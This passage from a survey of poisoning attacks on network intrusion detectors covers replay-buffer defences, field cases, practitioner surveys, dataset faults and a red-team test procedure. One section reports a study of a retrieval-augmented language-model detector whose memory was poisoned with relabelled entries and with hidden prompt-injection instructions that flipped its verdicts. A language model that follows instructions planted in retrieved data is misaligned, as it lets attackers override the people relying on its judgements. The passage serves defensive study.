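Lowering the threshold, lengthening the sequences and running two detectors in parallel made poisoning harder. On SWaT, the operators could have lowered the threshold to 0.05 without false alarms. Extending the sequences from 1 reading to 40 reduced the detector's F1 only from 0.846 to 0.824. The parallel detectors used sequences of 2 and 22 readings, and the system raised an alert if either did. On artificial signals, an attack that needed 8 and 5 samples against the separate detectors needed 62 against the pair. None of these measures guarantees safety, and Kravchik and colleagues tested the pair only against interpolation, but the burden on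 the defender is small.

Retraining the detector on a random mixture of clean old data and new data also helped. The attacker needed more poison, although he still succeeded. A replay buffer can therefore help protect a detector against poisoned new traffic, as long as nobody has corrupted the buffer.

### Language models that look up past incidents

Some newer detectors consult a memory that they never train on. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (Apurba, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with a memory of 2,000 labelled flows, each written as a short description. For each new flow, a search program finds the five most similar entries, and the model reads them before it classifies the flow.

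Poisoning a training set changes the model's weights, which apply to all traffic. A false entry in this store changes only the model's input, and only for flows similar enough to retrieve the entry. It takes effect as soon as the search can find it, with no retraining. Deleting it ends the effect at once, whereas deleting a false example from a replay buffer leaves the damage in the weights until further training undoes it.

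Apurba and colleagues added descriptions of attacks with the label changed to "harmless". The search ranks these highly for similar attacks, because it goes by the description. Their defence gives each entry a penalty and moves suspicious ones down the ranking. The part that matters for false labels compares the entry with the average position of each class:

penalty = (distance to its own label's average − distance to the nearest average) / distance to its own label's average.

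An attack relabelled as harmless might lie 5 units from the harmless average and 2 from an attack average. Its penalty is (5 − 2) / 5 = 0.6, and the program subtracts 0.3 times this penalty from the attack's ranking score. The table shows the macro-F1 on 499 test flows, averaged over three runs.

| Share of false entries | Without defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.270 | 0.274 |
| 1% | 0.265 | 0.270 |
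| 5% | 0.242 | 0.241 |
| 10% | 0.225 | 0.216 |
| 20% | 0.201 | 0.186 |
| 30% | 0.167 | 0.154 |

When 30% of the entries are false, the detector keeps 57% of its clean score with the defence and 62% without it. The defence therefore made things slightly worse, as it did at every rate from 5% upwards, although Apurba and colleagues report that it "recovers" the 57%. They suggest that moving entries around can push useful ones out of the top five. Many honest entries probably also lie closer to another class's average than to their own.

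The detector was weak to begin with, so we can infer little from these results about how a good one would behave. On the same test flows, XGBoost scored 0.678. In another test, the five retrieved entries included at least one of the right class for only 19% of flows. Five entries chosen at random from a store with ten equally common classes would include one about 41% of the time.

One or two false entries among the 2,000 changed nothing, presumably because the honest entries outnumbered them. Honest entries also protected the model from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions to the model in a stored entry. These instructions changed the verdict in at most 2.4% of cases when the model read five entries, but in 35% to 55% when it read only the entry with the instructions. The ranking defence can't help when the model reads only one entry, because there is no other entry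 to move up. Having the model read several entries, ideally from different contributors, is a simple precaution.

### Signatures, waiting periods and rollback

Ariffin et al. recommend protecting the buffer's integrity, auditing its contents and rechecking stored labels, but tested none of them. Apurba and colleagues similarly mention signed entries and human review. The reasoning behind these defences is sound, but there are few measurements of how well they work.

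To sign an example, a program combines its features, label and source with a secret key to produce a short code. If anyone later changes the label, the code no longer matches, and the program rejects the example before training. This would have stopped both attacks on the transformer's buffer, unless the attacker also had the key. Signing doesn't help if the example was already false when the program signed it. An attacker could also delete examples or restore old ones without invalidating any signatures, so the defender should also sign a list of everything in each version of the buffer.

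Versions also make rollback possible. Suppose a detector updates every Monday, a false example enters on 2 March, and someone finds it on 27 March, after four updates have used it. The defender restores the model and buffer from before 2 March, then repeats the four updates without the example. Restoring only the model would leave the example in the buffer, where it could poison the model again at the next update. Until the repeated updates finish, the detector can't recognise attacks it learned about in March. Repeating them also requires the month's full training data, which the buffer was supposed to make unnecessary, so a defender has to decide how many weeks of data to keep.

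Delayed admission holds new examples back until there has been time to check them. Later incident reports may show that a flow taken to be harmless was part of an intrusion. But examples of a new attack also stay out of training for just as long. On the server of students' home pages described earlier, a detector without updates did about as well as an updating one for three weeks, so a week's delay would have done little harm there. It could do a lot of harm during an outbreak of a new worm. In that case, a defender could train a temporary model on the new examples straight away and admit them to the permanent buffer only after the checks.

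A delay also slows gradual poisoning, because each step works only after the detector has learned the previous one. Fifteen steps take 15 weeks with weekly updates and 30 weeks with fortnightly ones. Kravchik and colleagues point out that over periods this long, normal drift may undo the poison or an operator may notice it. Someone still has to check the examples, and drift alarms don't reliably identify the ones to check. In *Online AutoML* (2026), a study of detectors for Internet of Things devices, the alarms never coincided with flipped labels and only rarely with examples with added noise.

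Checking the most unusual examples may work better. Yang, Lie and Papernot, in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, studied a system that picks 500 of about 6,200 new files for people to inspect. To succeed, malware has to fool the classifier and stay out of those 500. Adding more poison sometimes made the attack less successful, because the system's autoencoder had to tell many poisoned files apart and moved them away from typical harmless ones, which made them look suspicious. The study used files rather than network flows, and the attacker knew only a tenth of the original training data.

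The last check comes before a retrained model replaces the old one. Kloft and Laskov freeze updates depending on the false positive rate. *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues, 2026) examines a check that compares the two models on a small labelled sample. This check helped when the new model had too little training data, but had no average benefit when both models had equal amounts. In 13 replays of real traffic in time order, always installing the new model did no net harm compared with never updating.

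Those tests covered ordinary drift, not poisoning, and they suggest that a check of this kind is worth using only for the attacks it catches. Comparing the models' accuracy would have exposed the flipped buffer immediately but missed the backdoor in the 1% buffer. Scoring each type of attack separately would reveal forgetting, but not a trigger that never appears in the sample.

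## How far the attacks apply to deployed detectors

In nearly all the poisoning experiments, the researchers built the detectors themselves and used recorded or simulated traffic. There is much less evidence about attacks on deployed detectors, and the clearest comes from spam filters.

### Poisoning in the field

SpamBayes is a spam filter that learns from labelled mail. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in 2008 that an attacker who controls 1% of its training messages can make it useless. They also showed that an attacker can stop a chosen victim from receiving particular emails. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes real attempts to mislead Gmail's filter. Some of the most advanced groups of spammers were reporting huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam", and Google saw at least four large campaigns between late November 2017 and early 2018.

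This is label flipping in the direction that Huang and colleagues had thought difficult, but the spammers didn't have to trick any users because they could do the reporting themselves. Bursztein doesn't say how much spam got through as a result. Unlike with a mail service, strangers can't mark a NIDS's alerts as mistakes, so an attacker would need an analyst's account or have to rely on the traffic he sends.

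The case closest to intrusion detection is in *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that the American research non-profit MITRE still updates. Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment. Someone had used a code-rewriting program to turn one file into many variants and uploaded them within a short time to VirusTotal, a site where security companies share suspicious files. The variants shared 74% to 98% of their code and had the same compile time. Most of them wouldn't run, but several companies still began to classify them as the ransomware.

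Flagging a broken file does no direct harm, but a model trained on many broken copies might get worse at recognising working ones. MITRE does not say who was responsible, measure the damage or cite a published report, so its account is weak evidence that anyone meant to poison a classifier.

The July 2026 version of the catalogue contains 68 cases, 18 of them incidents and 50 exercises by researchers. None involves poisoning a NIDS. The security company Palo Alto Networks carried out two exercises on network detectors, but both tested evasion. In one, its researchers used about 60 million packet headers to build a detector for web traffic between malware and its operators. After they removed header fields that such traffic rarely needs, the detector classified the packets as harmless with more than 80% confidence. In the other, they added one string to the domain names that botnets generate,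 which cut detection from over 70% to under 25% for 16 botnet families.

An attacker who can do this has little reason to spend weeks poisoning a detector and waiting for someone to retrain it, which may explain the lack of reported cases. Poisoning may also go unnoticed. A poisoned detector that missed most attacks or flagged most harmless traffic would attract attention within hours, so the lack of reports is some evidence that large availability attacks are rare. It is hardly any evidence that backdoors are rare, because an intrusion that passes through a backdoor looks like any other missed attack. Investigators usually want to know how the intruder got in, and few would search old training data to find out why one alert was missing. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep such a discovery quiet.

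### What practitioners report

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 people who work with machine learning. Of these, 24 said that someone had circumvented one of their systems, but only five described an attack on the machine learning itself, and only two of those were poisoning. One account was vague. In the other, a partner company's employees, who were labelling training data, felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work. Another respondent described an accident in which a badly configured filter left one family of malware so common in the training data that the new model performed worse than the old one. These are only anecdotes, but none describes an outsider using a sophisticated algorithm.

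Respondents who thought poisoning was irrelevant to them most often said that outsiders had no access to their training data. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 practitioners about such access in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*. Of these, 71.6% said outsiders couldn't reach their training data, and 6.6% said the data were publicly accessible. But attackers can poison data before an organization collects them. Among the practitioners who said their training data were out of reach, about 17% got more than half of the data from public sources.

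The researchers then compared the practitioners' use of public data with the share of training data that attackers alter in published experiments, most of which were on images.

| Share of training data open to alteration | Poisoning papers | Backdoor papers | Practitioners |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 30.3% |
| Under 10% | 1 | 12 | 20.4% |
| 10% to 30% | 13 | 20 | Under 10.7% |
| Over 30% | 3 | 0 | Under 30.3% |

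The last two figures for practitioners are estimates, because the survey's answer options didn't match the ranges in the papers, and 20.7% of respondents gave no answer. Even so, practitioners were least likely to report the range that researchers studied most. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers often assume attackers can do more than is realistic.

That criticism applies to some of the network experiments, such as those that flipped 20% of the labels or poisoned a fifth of the homes in a federation. It is much weaker against the clean-label backdoors in botnet classifiers, which required poisoning between 0.1% and 1% of the training rows. About half of the practitioners used at least some public data, and some of them may have used enough of it to make such an attack possible.

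The 2023 survey also casts doubt on Severi and colleagues' view that companies were growing wary of third-party models. Of the respondents, 48.1% took models from third parties and trained them further, and only 24.3% used no third-party models. However, the survey covered every kind of AI, and only 13.7% of the respondents' companies, or about 37, were in cybersecurity. Downloading a ready-made model is routine for images or text but may be much less common for network traffic.

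The answers about access probably also understate the risk for network detectors. Someone who runs a NIDS can truthfully say that no outsider can open the training data, even though outsiders sent much of the traffic in it.

### What an outsider can do to a commercial product

If a vendor trains one detector on equal amounts of traffic from 1,000 customers, an attacker who produces 1% of one customer's traffic contributes 0.001% of the training data. Some experimental backdoors worked at that rate, but their attackers could alter records or falsify labels. To reach 0.1%, a more realistic rate for clean-label poisoning, the attacker would have to produce all of one customer's traffic or 1% of the traffic at 100 customers. A single intruder can't do that, but a botnet that contacts addresses all over the internet might, because its traffic reaches every customer.

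F-Secure's experiments showed that central training also protects less against the poisoning of rare events. It doesn't help an anomaly detector that learns what is normal at each site, because all of that detector's training data come from one customer.

Taking labels from several sources helps if the sources make different mistakes. If three sources each mislabel a certain kind of flow 10% of the time, all three will be wrong 0.1% of the time if their errors are independent, but 10% of the time if two of them copy the third. The VirusTotal case shows that several companies can accept the same bad files. Extra sources also don't protect against clean-label poisoning.

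Rules and other detectors can still catch an intruder after a backdoor has opened the way past the classifier. Suppose the backdoor hides 90% of his connections, signatures catch 60%, and a list of known bad addresses catches 50%. If the three work independently, the share that gets past all of them is

0.9 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.18, or 18%.

A real case supports this reasoning, although it involved evasion. In 2022, phishers altered company logos on their pages and fooled a commercial detector's image-comparison component. According to MITRE, the detector's other components still flagged the pages. But extra components help only if each can raise an alert by itself. In 2019, Skylight Cyber researchers found that an antivirus product from Cylance had a second model that could override the first and classify a file as safe. When they added features of harmless files to malware, the second model let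 it through.

The attacker also has trouble checking whether the poisoning worked. An outsider normally can't see a NIDS's alerts, and Bursztein advises defenders to give attackers as little feedback as possible. Attempting the intrusion may be the only way to find out. The attacker also can't be sure when the vendor retrains or whether the next version will use the same features.

All of this makes a commercial product with central training much harder to poison than a laboratory classifier. A detector that a company trains on its own traffic and runs with no other layer of defense is much closer to the ones in the experiments.

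### Faults in the test data

Good data on real attacks are scarce, and Saini and colleagues count this among the main gaps in research on attacks against NIDSs. Many experiments therefore use CIC-IDS2017 or its successor, CSE-CIC-IDS2018. Both are much newer than the KDD data, but they also have serious faults.

*Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* (Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen, 2021) traced many errors in CIC-IDS2017 to the way its makers turned packets into flows. The program they used ended a connection at the first closing packet and treated the remaining packets as a new flow. When the connection belonged to an attack, the leftover fragment was labelled "attack" too, although it contained nothing harmful. Correcting this and other errors meant rebuilding or relabelling more than 20% of the traffic. A follow-up in 2022 found similar errors in CSE-CIC-IDS2018.

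Labelling errors like these can hide part of the effect of poisoning. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 flows labelled as attacks, of which 200 are harmless fragments. A detector trained on data with the same errors flags all the fragments, because they look alike, and 720 of the 800 real attacks. Its measured recall is 92%, and its true recall is 90%. Poisoning then makes it miss another 180 real attacks. Measured recall falls by 18 points to 74%, but true recall falls by 22.5 points to 67.5%.

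A second fault is the shortcut, an accidental difference between attack traffic and harmless traffic that lets a model separate them without learning anything about attacks. Jacobs and colleagues found in 2022 that published models for network security often rely on shortcuts. They used Trustee, a tool they developed, to approximate each trained model with a decision tree small enough to read.

*In Search of netUnicorn* (2023) describes how persistent the problem is. The researchers trained four models and used Trustee to extract a decision tree from each. The top parts of the trees were identical and relied on time to live. The harmless traffic came from the University of California, Santa Barbara, where the network's flat structure gave almost all the machines that generated it the same time to live. After the researchers changed how they collected the data, the models relied on another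 shortcut, the amount of data that the responding machine advertised it could accept at the start of a connection. The researchers had to change their data collection again.

Shortcuts can make poisoning look more effective than it is. If a detector already associates certain values with benign traffic, a trigger that uses those values may need very few poisoned examples, or none. Time to live, one such shortcut, was the trigger in two of the backdoor experiments.

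Quirks in a test set can hide the damage done by poisoning. Suppose poisoning destroys a detector's ability to recognise how a botnet behaves, but every botnet flow in the test set has an unusual time-to-live value. The detector will still catch them all by that value, and the experiment will show no damage. On another network, where botnet traffic has ordinary values, it would miss them. An unpoisoned detector that had learned to recognise botnets only by their time to live would miss them too.

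Grosse and colleagues found that datasets in industry often have fewer features than those in research. Poisoned rows would probably be easier to find in a dataset with fewer features than in the data from the botnet experiments, which had about 1,100.

The poisoning rates and attack success rates measured on one benchmark are a poor guide to what would happen on a particular network, so a defender who wants to know has to repeat the experiment on data from that network.

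### Official guidance

NIST published the current edition of its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, in March 2025. It gives defenders and regulators common terms for attacks, attackers' goals and knowledge, and defences. It covers machine learning in general, so an operator can use it to decide which attacks to consider but not to set a safe limit for a particular NIDS.

In May 2025, American security agencies and partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued more practical guidance, *AI Data Security*. The agencies group the risks into data supply, deliberate tampering and drift. They advise organisations to record where data came from, check it for changes with cryptographic hashes, and sign trusted versions. Like signing a replay buffer, these measures protect data only after it has been collected.

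In July 2026, MITRE added advice on red-teaming, in which defenders attack their own systems to find weaknesses. MITRE recommends deciding beforehand what the attacker knows and can do, what counts as success, and when to stop. It also recommends measuring the effect on the whole system as well as on the model.

### A test for poisoning

A defender can combine this advice into a test that doesn't touch the working detector.

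The first step is to record, for every training example, the sensor or customer it came from, the address that sent it, the date, and who or what assigned the label. Without this record, the defender can't tell how much of the data one outsider could have supplied, or later remove the examples that came from a bad source.

The second is to keep a trusted set of harmless traffic and known attacks, collected separately from the training data. Bursztein calls this a golden dataset and recommends testing each new model on it and releasing only those that pass. The set needs enough examples of each type of attack. A detector that catches all 100 examples of a type could still have a true miss rate of about 3%, and one that catches all of only ten examples could have a rate as high as 26%.

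The defender then makes an isolated copy of the whole process, from raw traffic to finished model, and trains two detectors, one on the ordinary data and one on the same data plus a small number of planted examples. The defender keeps a record of which examples were planted. They include harmless recordings with a rare but possible pattern, to test for a backdoor, and attacks with flipped labels, to test the labelling checks. Planting traffic at the start of the process, rather than adding rows to the finished table, also shows whether the ordinary filters would have removed it.

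Finally, the defender counts the misses for each type of attack, with and without the planted pattern. The results might look like this:

| Test flows | Missed by the ordinary detector | Missed by the poisoned detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 floods | 10 | 11 |
| 500 scans | 25 | 26 |
| 200 botnet flows | 20 | 22 |
| The same 200 botnet flows with the planted pattern | 24 | 150 |

Across the first three rows combined, the miss rate rises only from 3.2% to 3.5%, too small a rise to prompt an investigation. The backdoor shows up in the last row. The ordinary detector catches 176 of the botnet flows with the pattern and misses 24. If the poisoned detector misses those 24 and 126 more, the attack success rate is 126 / 176, or about 72%. The ordinary detector's result on that row controls for evasion. Because training involves chance, the defender should repeat the comparison several times before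 trusting a small difference.

Repeating the test with fewer planted examples shows roughly how many an attacker would need. Suppose the backdoor stops working with fewer than 1,000 planted rows in a training set of two million. The defender could then follow Bursztein's advice to limit how much each source contributes, and accept at most 200 rows from any one address. An attacker would need at least five addresses, which anyone with a botnet would easily have, so the limit should also apply to whole customers and address ranges.

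The test covers only the kinds of poison the defender thought to plant, and a cleverer attacker might need fewer examples. Afterwards, the defender should delete the copy and the planted data so they can't leak into real training. As MITRE advises, any attack that worked should become a permanent test, and the defender should repeat the exercise whenever the system changes, such as when it gets a new data source or new features.
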